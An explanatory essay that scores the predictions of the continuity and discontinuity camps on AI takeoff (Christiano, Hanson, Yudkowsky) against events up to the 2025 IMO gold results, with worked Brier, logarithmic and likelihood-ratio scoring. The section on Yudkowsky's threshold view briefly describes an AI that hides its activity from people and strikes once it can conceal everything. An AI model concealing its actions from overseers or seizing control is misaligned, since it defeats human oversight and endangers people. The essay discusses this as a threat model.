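# Scoring the predictions of the continuity and discontinuity camps in AI against events since 2019

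## What the two camps disagreed about

*Takeoff* is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Two loose camps have argued since 2008 over what that period will look like. The continuity camp expects that before powerful AI arrives, slightly weaker AI will already have affected the world nearly as much. The discontinuity camp expects AI's ability or impact to rise abruptly once it crosses a threshold. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano have made the best-known arguments for continuity, though they disagree with each other about many other things. Most of the case for discontinuity comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, and from people close to him.

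Scott Alexander explained the practical stakes of the dispute in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten. A gradual takeoff would be obvious before it became dangerous. Researchers could test AI slightly below human level, governments would have time to react, and many competing actors would shape the outcome. A sudden takeoff would come with little warning, so researchers would need safety methods ready in advance, without trial and error, and whoever built the first such system would control the process.

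### When, how fast, and whether there is a jump

People who argue about takeoff often merge three questions: when powerful AI arrives, how fast the last stretch goes, and whether progress jumps along the way. It is natural to assume that someone who expects continuity also expects a long wait. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, supplies a counterexample. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* lays out the case for a position that its writers ascribe to people there, namely that the safest course is for powerful AI to come soon and to come by small steps. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do.)

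AI progress can also be fast without any jumps. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compared it to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly above or below its neighbours but the slope is still dangerous for a skier. He was describing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson that has no jump in it. Davidson nonetheless predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

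AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above what past progress would predict. Its size is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the past rate. If the best score on a test has risen by two points a year and one new system adds twenty points within a year, the size is ten years. AI Impacts found no argument that persuaded it that a large discontinuity around AGI is more likely than the very low base rate for all technologies would suggest, though it calls the question open. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, treated the sudden emergence of AGI and an explosive aftermath as separate hypotheses.

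The vocabulary has added to the confusion. Christiano called the gradual picture "slow takeoff" but pointed out that AI affects the world sooner in it than in the sudden picture. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky wrote that he found this disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come later. Each had a point, because Christiano was counting back from the arrival of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and Yudkowsky was counting forward from 2021.

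### The debate from 2008 to 2022

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the first round, a long exchange of blog posts from late 2008. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, which they called "foom". Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which builds tools that help build better tools and plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

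Hanson's real-world comparison was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and his team had dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky put more weight on how quickly a process's output feeds back into it, and thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not.

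By Alexander's account, Hanson expected change over decades or longer, as in the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky expected it to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting. The two debated again in person in 2011, and Yudkowsky set out his case in a technical report in 2013. Hanson had expected the first human-level machines to be uploaded human brains. As machine learning advanced faster than brain uploading, Christiano became the main advocate of gradual change.

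*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), published on 24 February 2018, is the most-discussed statement of the continuity view. It predicts that world output will double over a full four-year interval before it first doubles within one year, which people could in principle check.

The MIRI conversations followed, mostly in the autumn of 2021. On 14 September Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay passage by passage in a chatroom while others watched, and then the two debated it. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took part in the discussion a week later. Richard Ngo, Rohin Shah and Carl Shulman took part in other conversations in the series. MIRI deliberately published the transcripts raw, and released the last of them at the end of February 2022, according to MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022). They are chat logs in which the participants often revise a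 number a few lines after giving it.

### Why Christiano expects precursors

Christiano observes that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody usually builds it first. He then claims that AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would still transform the world, bringing growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. Yudkowsky more or less accepts the observation but disputes the claim about impact.

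Competition is supposed to make the claim true. If a goal is obviously valuable, many people pursue it by many routes, and in fields with a lot of spending, most progress is gradual by most measures. New ideas still appear, but a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one. In a large field, investors notice it well before it catches up, so observers see two continuous curves approaching each other. In his exchange with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano agreed that the difference was one of "innovation" against "industry", and argued that innovations start small and have become industries by the time they matter much. He thought AI would resemble computers, semiconductors, aircraft, trains, solar panels and "basically anything else", and said that the AI Yudkowsky described would resemble nuclear weapons. He thought even the atomic bomb was less abrupt than what Yudkowsky expected,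 since it took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for roughly 35% of the world's spending on munitions.

Christiano applied the same reasoning to AI that improves AI, arguing that a system mediocre at this will come before one that is great at it. His rough guess was that the time a system would need to foom halves each year. Two years is 8,760 times as long as two hours, which is about thirteen halvings. On that guess, a system able to foom in two years would appear about thirteen years before one able to do it in two hours, and would have finished long before the faster one existed. Yudkowsky agreed that the two-year system comes first, but doubted that it clearly comes more than two years before the two-hour system. If it does not, the faster system can arrive while the slower one is still improving itself.

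### Why Yudkowsky expects a threshold

Yudkowsky accepts that inventions have precursors, but denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. He points out that no cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not aircraft that flew 80% slower than the Flyer.

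Part of his reasoning is about technology. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, added relatively little to earlier AI methods yet broke the trend in playing strength. Part is about an AI's surroundings. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has reason to wait, while one that can hide everything has reason to strike, so a small gain in concealment produces a large change in behaviour. Self-improvement adds a feedback loop, which he compared to a nuclear chain reaction, where each generation of neutrons is some multiple of the one before. Two reactors with nearly identical engineering could have multiples of 1.001 and 0.999. Over ten thousand generations, the number of neutrons would grow about 22,000-fold in the first and shrink to about one part in 22,000 in the second.

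Yudkowsky's main case is humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees have, on his estimate, at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but far less than 10% of the human effect on the planet. In Alexander's version, the steps from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second produced a species that could take over the world. Christiano replied that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both could go unused for a long time. He argued that AI companies want useful products and will not leave such changes unused. Yudkowsky answered that the case still shows that a small modification can turn a brain built for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals into one that can build a nuclear plant.

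That seems right, but we can't infer from a single case how likely AI developers are to find such a modification, or how late they would find it. Christiano's reply is a good reason to give the chimpanzee example less weight, as Alexander ended up doing, but it adds little support for expecting smooth progress. That expectation has to rest on the record of other technologies.

Yudkowsky also argues that regulation and slow adoption would keep imperfect AI from mattering much to the economy, even if the technology improved smoothly. He described a self-driving car that copes with 99% of road situations as "economically almost worthless", and he noted that rich countries already decline to raise their output by opening borders or building houses. He therefore expects world output to stay on trend until an AI is capable enough to bypass human institutions altogether. This makes his view hard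 to test, because he predicts normal growth right up to the catastrophe.

### A difference of degree

Christiano and Yudkowsky drew different lessons from the progress of Go programs. Christiano estimated that the programs had improved by about one stone (a unit of playing strength) a year from 1980 to 2015, and he first put DeepMind's programs about five years ahead of the competition. Yudkowsky suspected that the measure had been chosen in hindsight to make the result look predictable. Christiano said the graph he had used dated from 2014, but he redid the calculation in Elo points, the usual rating scale for players. DeepMind's figures put its later program about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012, which at 200 points a year is sixteen years of progress in roughly five. After some adjustments, he settled on about ten years ahead of schedule and conceded that this was much more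 than his first estimate. It did not change his general view, because very few people had been working on Go. That defence is fair, but it depends heavily on which fields count as crowded, and that should preferably be decided beforehand.

Cotra doubted that Yudkowsky and Christiano were so far apart on the technology itself. As she understood him, Yudkowsky thought going from subhuman to superhuman AI might take anywhere from two hours to a couple of years, and Christiano expected roughly a couple of years. She suggested that much of their disagreement was about how much impact the earlier systems would have. In the last transcript of their discussions, published in 2022, Yudkowsky began with an "iota" of evidence for Christiano. He then brought up EfficientZero, a program said to learn Atari games from 100,000 frames of play, which he thought would falsify Christiano's view of current AI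 if the claim was true.

Christiano gave probabilities in a separate online exchange with a reader who thought his model of progress was too confident. He put about 30% on a fast takeoff, meaning a one-year doubling of world output with no four-year doubling before it, and 10–20% on the more extreme world that Yudkowsky imagines. The camps therefore differ in degree, and even a sudden takeoff would not by itself refute Christiano, because he gave it a substantial probability.

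Christiano and Yudkowsky did not expect the next few years to look very different, and Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view yielded hardly any short-term predictions. They did make a few dated forecasts, including one about AI and the mathematics olympiad. Beyond those, the two sides made checkable claims about five matters. The first and broadest is the economy, where Christiano expects AI to have large effects on output, revenue and work before it becomes overwhelming, and Yudkowsky expects very little. The second is whether AI capability will follow trend lines. The third is sudden gains at particular tasks. Christiano told Cotra and Yudkowsky in 2021 that there were "fewer and fewer big surprises", while Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind program whose predictions of protein structure had shocked specialists. The fourth is the gap between laboratories. Hanson argued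 in 2008 that leaking information and shared standards keep competitors close together, while Yudkowsky held in 2021 that DeepMind alone knew how to combine so many pieces into one working system. The fifth is the speed of automated AI research and of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Christiano expects AI to be mediocre at improving AI for years before it is great at it. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky suggested that this period would last a month, or possibly an hour.

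## How to select the statements and make vague ones scorable

Few of the claims on these five matters are forecasts with a probability and a date. Most are remarks from essays or chat logs, in words like "smooth", "big surprise" or "a few years". Readers in either camp can later interpret these words so that their own side turns out to be right.

In 1951 the office of Sherman Kent, an analyst at the US Central Intelligence Agency, warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent what odds this meant and was startled when he said about 65 to 35 in favour. Kent then put the same question to the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* he proposed tying each phrase to a range, so that "probable" would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points.

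The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting probability forecasts from 284 political experts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he described how they defended forecasts that had failed. Some said the event had almost happened, and others said it was still coming and they had only got the timing wrong. Both defences are much easier to make when a forecast has no number or deadline. Vagueness also hurts forecasters who were right, because they can't show that they meant what later happened.

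### From a quotation to a scorable version

Making a remark from the takeoff debate scorable takes six steps: find the original wording and date, check that the person said it, record its conditions and deadline, write a scorable version before looking at the outcome, ask what the other camp expected, and then either score the claim or mark it unresolved. A scorable version restates the claim with a measure, a threshold, a date and a judge.

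The wording matters because the speakers revised their claims as they talked. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, the transcript of a discussion in September 2021, Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever innovation did more good than spending four times as much on computation. Yudkowsky asked about the transformer, the 2017 neural-network design behind modern language models. Christiano looked up the original paper and found gains of roughly 100-fold for English–German translation and 10-fold for English–French. He explained that he meant such gains get harder over time, and that he did not expect more of that size. The two versions are about an hour apart, and a scorer who quotes only the earlier one will score Christiano on a claim he did not mean.

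It is just as easy to misattribute a claim. In an online discussion of fast takeoff, one writer reported that Christiano had cited a failed prediction by Yudkowsky that powerful AI would come from a small group and not from a large industry. Christiano's sentence had described Yudkowsky as "incorrectly predicting" that physicists were wrong about the Higgs boson and "expressing the view" that real AI would probably come from a small group. A reader checked the sentence and interpreted "incorrectly" as applying only to the Higgs boson. The writer then changed the text to say that Christiano had offered the small-group view as evidence against Yudkowsky's judgement.

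The reader was right to object. Christiano did write that the idea of nine people taking over the world with AI looks, if anything, even less likely than it did when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated it. But he also doubted that Yudkowsky had made many precise predictions on the subject, and therefore that anyone could evaluate his record. A scorer may use the expectation because it is Yudkowsky's own, but needs separate evidence to conclude that it has already failed.

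The next step is to identify the conditions attached to each prediction. Christiano's predictions depend heavily on how crowded a field is. In Christiano and Yudkowsky, a transcript from November 2021, he ranked some fields from most neglected to most crowded: learning Atari games from very little play, language modelling in 2016, computer vision in 2014, language modelling in 2021, and computer vision in 2021. He expected anything close to transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution) to be far more crowded than all of these. A large jump therefore counts little against his view on a neglected Atari test, but heavily in a field more crowded than 2021 language modelling.

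One of Christiano's readers objected that how crowded a field is depends on where one draws its boundary. Powered flight was fairly uncrowded when the Wright brothers took it up, but flight as a whole, including balloons and airships, was not. Anyone who draws the boundary after a surprise can always draw it narrowly enough to excuse the surprise. Scorers can guard against this by defining the field as it was understood before the result, and counting the people or money in it at that time.

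Vague deadlines also need to be made specific. Christiano also said that "in a few years" even a fourfold jump from one clever idea would surprise him very much. Yudkowsky asked how many years "a few" was, and how large a jump would be shocking if it happened tomorrow. Without an answer, a scorer can't tell whether the prediction already applied in 2023, so neither a jump that year nor the absence of one can be scored.

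A scorer working in late 2026 already knows how most of these claims turned out, so can't write the scorable versions blind. The best substitute is to take the measure and the threshold from the speakers. Christiano and colleagues came close to writing a scorable claim on 24 September 2021. Yudkowsky imagined that in 2023 DeepMind would release a translation program about as good as a human, with a graph showing that it matched the previous best system using a twelfth of the computation. Christiano asked how good Google's own translation would be by then, and whether the market was large compared with the cost of the research. He also specified that he meant the computation used to train a model, not to run it. Yudkowsky noted that the previous best system in his story was a year old, and that a critic might object to the comparison.

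Yudkowsky and Christiano also settled on the direction of the comparison. Matching an old result with a tenth of the computation is harder than getting a new result that the old method could not reach with ten times as much, and both said that matching the old result would impress them more. Christiano agreed that a tenfold win by DeepMind over Google Brain on translation within the next year would be "a significant strike" against his view. This version needs only a judge to be scorable, but Yudkowsky doubted that companies would publish the figures a judge would need.

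Some remarks still have two fair readings after these steps. Scoring both and reporting whether the verdict changes is better than picking one while already knowing what happened.

A correct prediction earns a camp more credit the less the other camp expected the outcome, and an outcome that both camps expected earns neither any credit. For example, a benchmark staying on its trend line for another year would not count for Christiano. Yudkowsky said in the same discussion that he too expects a measurable trend to continue, at least for the next step, partly because people work to raise whatever number others are watching. He similarly said that if investment in a single model passed $50 billion, he would start to feel a little more as if he lived in Christiano's world, because his own view allowed such spending but Christiano's predicted it more narrowly.

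Some claims have to stay unresolved because their deadline has not arrived, their condition was never met, or nobody collected the data. Scorers should not treat these claims as draws or count them as half a success for anyone.

### Brier scores, logarithmic scores and bits

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared distance between a forecast and what happened. In its common form, the score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

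The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. In base 2, the 80% forecast scores −0.32 if the event happens and −2.32 if it doesn't. Scores closer to zero are better.

Under both the Brier and logarithmic rules, forecasters get the best average score by stating the probability they believe. The rules differ mainly in how they treat people who were nearly certain and wrong. Suppose an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are −6.6 and −10.0. Someone who gave the event zero gets a Brier score of 1 and a logarithmic score of negative infinity.

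The likelihood ratio is more useful here than a Brier score, which suits a forecaster who has made many predictions with numerical probabilities. The takeoff debate produced few of those, and the question is which of two views did better. The likelihood ratio is the probability that one view gave to an outcome, divided by the probability that the other view gave it. By Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs on new evidence, we multiply the odds between the two views by this ratio. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio, which is also the difference between the two views' logarithmic scores, is the number of bits of credit, so one bit doubles the odds. A forecaster with an excellent Brier score gets no bits if the rival gave the same probabilities.

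Christiano used this measure in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* for the mathematics olympiad forecast, where Yudkowsky's probability was twice his own. He wrote in advance that Yudkowsky would get "1 bit of epistemic credit" for a win, and that the result might move his own chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. That change takes a likelihood ratio of 7 to 3, or about 1.2 bits, while a single bit would have taken him to 46%. The first figure is about Yudkowsky as a forecaster and the second is about takeoff, but they are close enough to suggest that Christiano thought about both in roughly the same way.

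### EfficientZero

The argument over EfficientZero in November 2021 shows why a threshold should be written down first. Yudkowsky claimed that the program would falsify Christiano's view. He based this on comparing its 100,000 frames, about two hours of Atari play, with the 200 million on which DeepMind's MuZero had trained, which suggested a gain of up to 2,000-fold. But MuZero had apparently reached a higher level of play by the end of its training, so the two frame counts were not for the same level of performance.

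Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, cited the paper's headline result, average and median scores 2.7 and 2.8 times the previous best. Yudkowsky replied that a ratio of game scores means little. He wanted to know how many frames the earlier method would have needed to match the new scores, and Christiano agreed that frames were the natural unit. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, made the only estimate, about four times as many, by extending a line on a graph. Nobody had measured the number properly, and the paper's first author told Yudkowsky that the necessary runs would take too much time and computing power.

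Christiano thought the true figure was probably above four, which made the result at least possibly surprising to him. But he guessed that earlier progress on this test had been about fourfold one year and twofold the next, so another fourfold gain would be fairly ordinary. He also argued that few people had been working on the problem. A much smaller academic group, not MuZero's, had held the record for learning from so little play, and EfficientZero had largely combined that group's method of predicting the game with MuZero's method of searching ahead.

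Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy then asked why Yudkowsky had not withdrawn the word "falsifying" if the gain was only fourfold. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky admitted that he had first imagined a gain of ten to a hundred times and should have made clear that Gwern's estimate weakened the point. He said that a fourfold gain over two years was the standard speed of software improvement and no challenge to Christiano.

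Three weeks later, Christiano wrote that the gain looked much smaller than Yudkowsky had first believed. DeepMind had published similar results almost immediately, so outsiders had not pulled ahead of it, and it seemed not to have cared much about this measure. Yudkowsky broadly agreed and told him "you win a Bayes point". He partly blamed himself for rushing in with exciting news, since authors tend to present their results in the most exciting way.

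Christiano had said that an opponent can't win much by citing isolated events to which he himself would give a probability of, say, 10%. The opponent has to give such events more than 10%, and must then give less to the dull results that make up the other 90%. Christiano added that he did not really put this event as low as 10%, and that the figure depended on how hard DeepMind had already tried.

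Suppose a rival gives each surprise 20% where Christiano gives 10%. When a surprise happens, the likelihood ratio is 2 and the rival gains one bit. When an ordinary result happens, the rival loses 0.17 bits, because it had 80% on that result and Christiano had 90%. Nine ordinary results lose the rival about 1.5 bits, so after ten results with one surprise, the rival is half a bit behind. Christiano also has the better average Brier score, 0.09 against 0.10. With two surprises in ten, the rival would be ahead by about 0.6 bits. The two would break even at roughly one surprise in seven results.

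On these numbers, the EfficientZero episode, which ended as an ordinary result, gives about 0.17 bits of evidence in Christiano's favor. Several people argued about it for most of November, but Christiano himself called it a small update that belonged in a larger portfolio. People also keep score in a biased way, because they remember and argue about surprises such as AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 but rarely mention that a benchmark improved about as much as it did last year. A fair count therefore needs a list of which results to include, made before any surprises occur.

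### Views that resist near-term tests

Yudkowsky accepted the need for a portfolio but said that even sharp and jerky progress has to look slow almost all the time. If his view is right, Christiano will gain a little credit in most weeks and Yudkowsky will win it back "once every year or two".

That position is coherent, but the range matters more than it seems. Suppose Yudkowsky gives each week a 2% chance of a big surprise and Christiano gives it 1%. If there is one surprise in a year, Yudkowsky finishes about a quarter of a bit ahead, but if there is only one in two years, he finishes about half a bit behind. Someone who won't say which frequency he expects can count either result as a success.

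Yudkowsky gave several reasons for offering so few near-term predictions, mostly in Christiano and colleagues. He thought that he and Christiano would make similar forecasts for the next year, since each believed his own view fitted the present world and would extend current trends. If he pointed out that AI was taking less and less time to go from human level to superhuman level at each task, he expected Christiano to agree to follow that trend, leaving them nothing to bet on. He also thought that developers learn to push up the measures people can bet on, so scores stay on track but no longer reflect the ability they were meant to measure. More basically, he doesn't regard the arrival of AGI as the culmination of trends in earlier technology. He compares it to the Wright Flyer's first flight, which in his view nobody could have predicted by studying the travel industry.

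Christiano found this frustrating because Yudkowsky kept saying that reality surprises people like Christiano. Christiano argued that if his way of reasoning does badly in practice, Yudkowsky should be able to name a future question on which it will do badly. He offered to bet on any topic in AI that Yudkowsky chose. He accepted that they might agree about everything observable and differ only about AGI, but said that neither could then claim that the evidence so far favoured him. Cotra suggested taking a set of benchmarks and betting on how many would break upward from their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky agreed in principle but worried that they would never settle what counted as a break.

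Yudkowsky and Christiano both had a point. A view can be true without predicting what will happen next year, so Yudkowsky's reluctance to make near-term predictions isn't evidence against his account of how AI development ends. But a view that gets credit for past surprises must also lose credit for poor predictions in ordinary years, so someone who declines to put numbers on the future can't count AlphaGo as a successful prediction. Christiano was partly responsible for Yudkowsky's difficulty, because whenever Yudkowsky proposed a test, he complained, he was told that present conditions were too unlike the ones Christiano had in mind.

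Where Yudkowsky gave no number, a scorer can partly fill the gap by comparing Christiano with the public forecasts of the time, especially those of superforecasters, people with unusually good records on short-term questions. These forecasts can't stand in for Yudkowsky's own view, because he did not promise to agree with superforecasters and pointed out that they had got AlphaGo wrong. But he accepted that Christiano could earn general credit by beating them. Doing so would show that Christiano's style of reasoning works, though it would give little evidence about how AGI arrives.

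Claims about only the final phase are even harder to score. In Christiano and Yudkowsky, Christiano said that AI will improve gradually even at making further AI progress without human input, and that people can measure this. Yudkowsky answered that things take off at some sufficiently high level, as they did when humans emerged from earlier hominids. He gave no level or date, so no result from before the takeoff can count directly against him.

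The two men therefore looked for earlier signs. Yudkowsky named $10 trillion spent on training one model, or salaries of $20 million a year for fairly good programmers, as strong signs of Christiano's world. He noticed that these could only count in Christiano's favor, because Christiano did not have to say that they would happen soon. Christiano's signs of Yudkowsky's world included AI that could fully replace human programmers while investment in improving it stayed small, and a DeepMind demonstration that created ten times as much value as its research had cost.

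Yudkowsky and Christiano got furthest with the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about the distribution of prime numbers. Yudkowsky suggested that a machine proof before any large AI-driven growth in world output would fit his view better than Christiano's. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a proof would come before sustained growth of 7% a year, and guessed that Yudkowsky would say over 90%. With Yudkowsky at 90%, he would outscore Christiano by 1.4 bits if the proof came first, and Christiano would outscore him by 2.7 bits if the growth did.

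Yudkowsky would not accept the 90%. He was mainly confident that the growth would not come before the world ended. He put the chance of a proof before the end at only about 40% if the end came within about five years, and perhaps 65% if it took longer. Much of the remaining probability was on a third outcome, in which the world ends before either happens and no one can score the prediction. On 24 September Christiano said that he wouldn't find an early proof so surprising after all. The test had seemed worth more than one bit of evidence, but it lost most of that value before there was any result to score.

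### Outcomes that share a cause

Bits can be added only when the outcomes are independent given each view. Suppose a rival gives each of five benchmarks a 60% chance of a sudden gain next year, and the continuity camp gives each 30%. If all five jump, adding the bits gives the rival five bits and multiplies the odds by 32. But if one new model caused all five jumps, they are closer to a single event measured five times, and the rival should get closer to one bit.

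Financial predictions have the same problem. When an AI laboratory signs a large contract for computing power, AI investment, the cloud company's revenue and the chipmaker's sales all rise. Scoring these as three separate successes for Christiano would count the same boom three times.

The three EfficientZero events overlap as well. Part of the evidence that DeepMind had a similar result, and that it cared little about the measure, came from the same DeepMind paper. Christiano handled this sensibly by grouping the events. He said he would have moved towards Yudkowsky if only one of the three had gone Christiano's way, so the question was how likely each man had thought it that at least two would. A scorer can do the same with any cluster by asking each camp for a probability for the whole group. Where nobody gave one, it is safer to score only one measure from each cluster.

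### The statements

The statements below are specific enough to be worth scoring, though most leave something unspecified. The one about benchmark trends is Cotra's summary of Christiano's position.

| Speaker | Date | Measure | Continuity camp expected | Discontinuity camp expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and Yudkowsky | 2021–22 | AI of gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad by the end of 2025 | Unlikely | Unlikely, but about twice as probable |
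| Christiano | November 2021 | Quality of live machine translation in 2024 | As good as a better-than-average bilingual person typing at full speed, probably from Google | Very good translation within reach, with less certainty about who builds it |
| Christiano | November 2021 | Full self-driving from Tesla in 2024 | One chance in three | No number |
| Christiano | February 2018 | A four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling | Probably yes | Output near its trend until AI can bypass human institutions |
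| Yudkowsky | September 2021 | Investment in a single model, from $50 billion up to $10 trillion | Spending rises with the value of AI | $50 billion possible, $10 trillion much less likely |
| Cotra, for Christiano | September 2021 | Benchmark performance as models grow | On trend | Mostly on trend, with occasional upward breaks |
| Christiano | September 2021 | One innovation that matches the old best result in a crowded field with a tenth of the training computation | Rare, and rarer as fields grow | More gains as large as the transformer's |
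| Hanson and Yudkowsky | 2008 | Lead of one AI project over all its rivals | Small, because ideas leak and spread | Possibly decisive, even for a small group |
| Christiano | November 2021 | Time between AI that is valuable for automating research and AI far beyond human ability | Years | Possibly a month or less |

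## Scoring the mathematics olympiad forecast

The forecast about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the only statement in the table for which both Christiano and Yudkowsky gave a number. The IMO is a yearly contest in which school students attempt three problems in each of two sessions of four and a half hours. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. The score needed for gold varies each year, and about 8% of contestants reach it.

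The numbers come from an online exchange in November 2021. Yudkowsky wrote that he would not be surprised by shocking headlines about automated theorem proving in 2023 and a gold medal for an AI in 2024. Christiano put the probability of a gold in 2024 at around 1%. When a reader mentioned that the forecasting site Metaculus had about 8% for 2025, Yudkowsky replied that his own probability was at least 16%. Christiano said less than 4%.

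Christiano then considered in which of the ten contests from 2011 to 2020 a very impressive theorem prover could have won gold. He could imagine it in two, while four seemed tough but possible and four seemed out of reach. He had underestimated how often solving four of the six problems is enough for gold, so he raised his probability of an AI winning gold between 2022 and 2025 to 8%. He put 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those years.

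### Whether the 2025 results met the terms

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had solved the first five of that year's six problems. Each model scored 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold.

*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reported that IMO coordinators had graded DeepMind's answers by the same criteria as the students'. OpenAI arranged its own grading, in which three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently and a score counted once all three agreed. OpenAI's process met the standard Christiano had set before the 2025 contest. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he said he expected companies to grade themselves and would accept their conclusion if it looked defensible.

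In the same comment, he also required that the system exist before 15 July 2025 and that its makers not adjust it after seeing the problems. It had four and a half hours for each day's problems and got no partial credit. It could draft many proofs as long as it chose one itself, but a company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best. Both companies said they had kept to the time limit. They also announced their results within a week of the exam, and Christiano had promised to give attempts made that quickly the benefit of the doubt. DeepMind had given its model a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general tips on IMO problems, which his terms did not rule out.

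Outsiders could check the proofs but not how the companies had produced them. The IMO confirmed that DeepMind's answers were complete and correct, but its review did not cover the model or the process. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that such results depend heavily on the time allowed, the number of parallel attempts and human help, and that a team that does badly can withdraw without telling anyone. Silent withdrawals would spoil a comparison between companies, but they matter much less here because the forecast was about whether any AI would succeed. A large number of hidden attempts by one company would break Christiano's terms, and the only evidence on that point is what the companies have said.

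Christiano confirmed the result, and the market, which had stood at 45% shortly before the contest, resolved to yes. The July gold satisfies both Yudkowsky's and Christiano's wording of the deadline. Yudkowsky had originally spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant a system built before the contest. Christiano said he would have put the probability at about 10% if attempts on the 2025 problems were allowed until the end of the year.

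Stricter wording could have reversed the verdict. Another market, *ai wins math olympiad in 2025*, would pay out only if one of two competitions, the IMO Grand Challenge or the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad, showed that an AI had won. Its "yes" shares traded at a tenth of a cent after the gold medals. The Grand Challenge required the winning AI to be open-source, but Christiano and Yudkowsky had both dropped that condition in 2021. A scorer who knew they had been discussing the Grand Challenge, but not that they had dropped the condition, would have declared Christiano the winner.

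### One bit, or less

Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so the likelihood ratio is 2, or one bit, in Yudkowsky's favour. Someone who had considered the two equally reliable would move from even odds to 2 to 1, or a 67% chance that Yudkowsky is the better guide. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 to 0.84 in Christiano's favour, or 0.13 bits, which would have moved even odds only to about 1.1 to 1.

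Their Brier scores are 0.71 for Yudkowsky and 0.85 for Christiano. Both scores are poor, since both men thought a gold medal unlikely.

Christiano would have needed nearly eight wins of this kind to make up for one loss. This was fair because he expected to win far more often. By his own probabilities, each forecaster's average gain would be small (0.04 bits for Christiano and 0.05 for Yudkowsky), so neither could expect a single question like this to settle much.

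Yudkowsky might have scored higher. He had said "at least" 16%, and Christiano invited him to name a higher figure in advance so that both would have more at stake. Yudkowsky didn't, and Christiano, after emailing him, treated the forecast as exactly 16%. At 32%, Yudkowsky would have won two bits and risked losing 0.44. His 16% would also have won two bits if Christiano had kept his earlier 4% forecast for gold. Christiano said at the time that he deserved to lose some points for the 4% regardless of the outcome. He had abandoned it within the week without seeing any new AI progress, so the change mostly shows that he had misremembered the contest.

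There are good reasons to count the result as less than a full bit. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano originally advised readers who gave the two men equal weight to double Yudkowsky's if he won. A commenter called this far too strong and suggested a factor of about 1.05, which is 0.07 bits. Christiano moved the advice to a footnote and added that it would be reasonable not to update much. He explained that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, whereas people want to know whose model of AI is right. Readers also have other evidence about the two men that overlaps with this result.

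Suppose, as a rough illustration, there is a one in four chance that the two numbers followed from the two men's views of AI, and that otherwise both views implied 12%. Yudkowsky's view then implied a 13% chance of a gold medal, and Christiano's implied 11%. The ratio falls to 1.18, or about a quarter of a bit.

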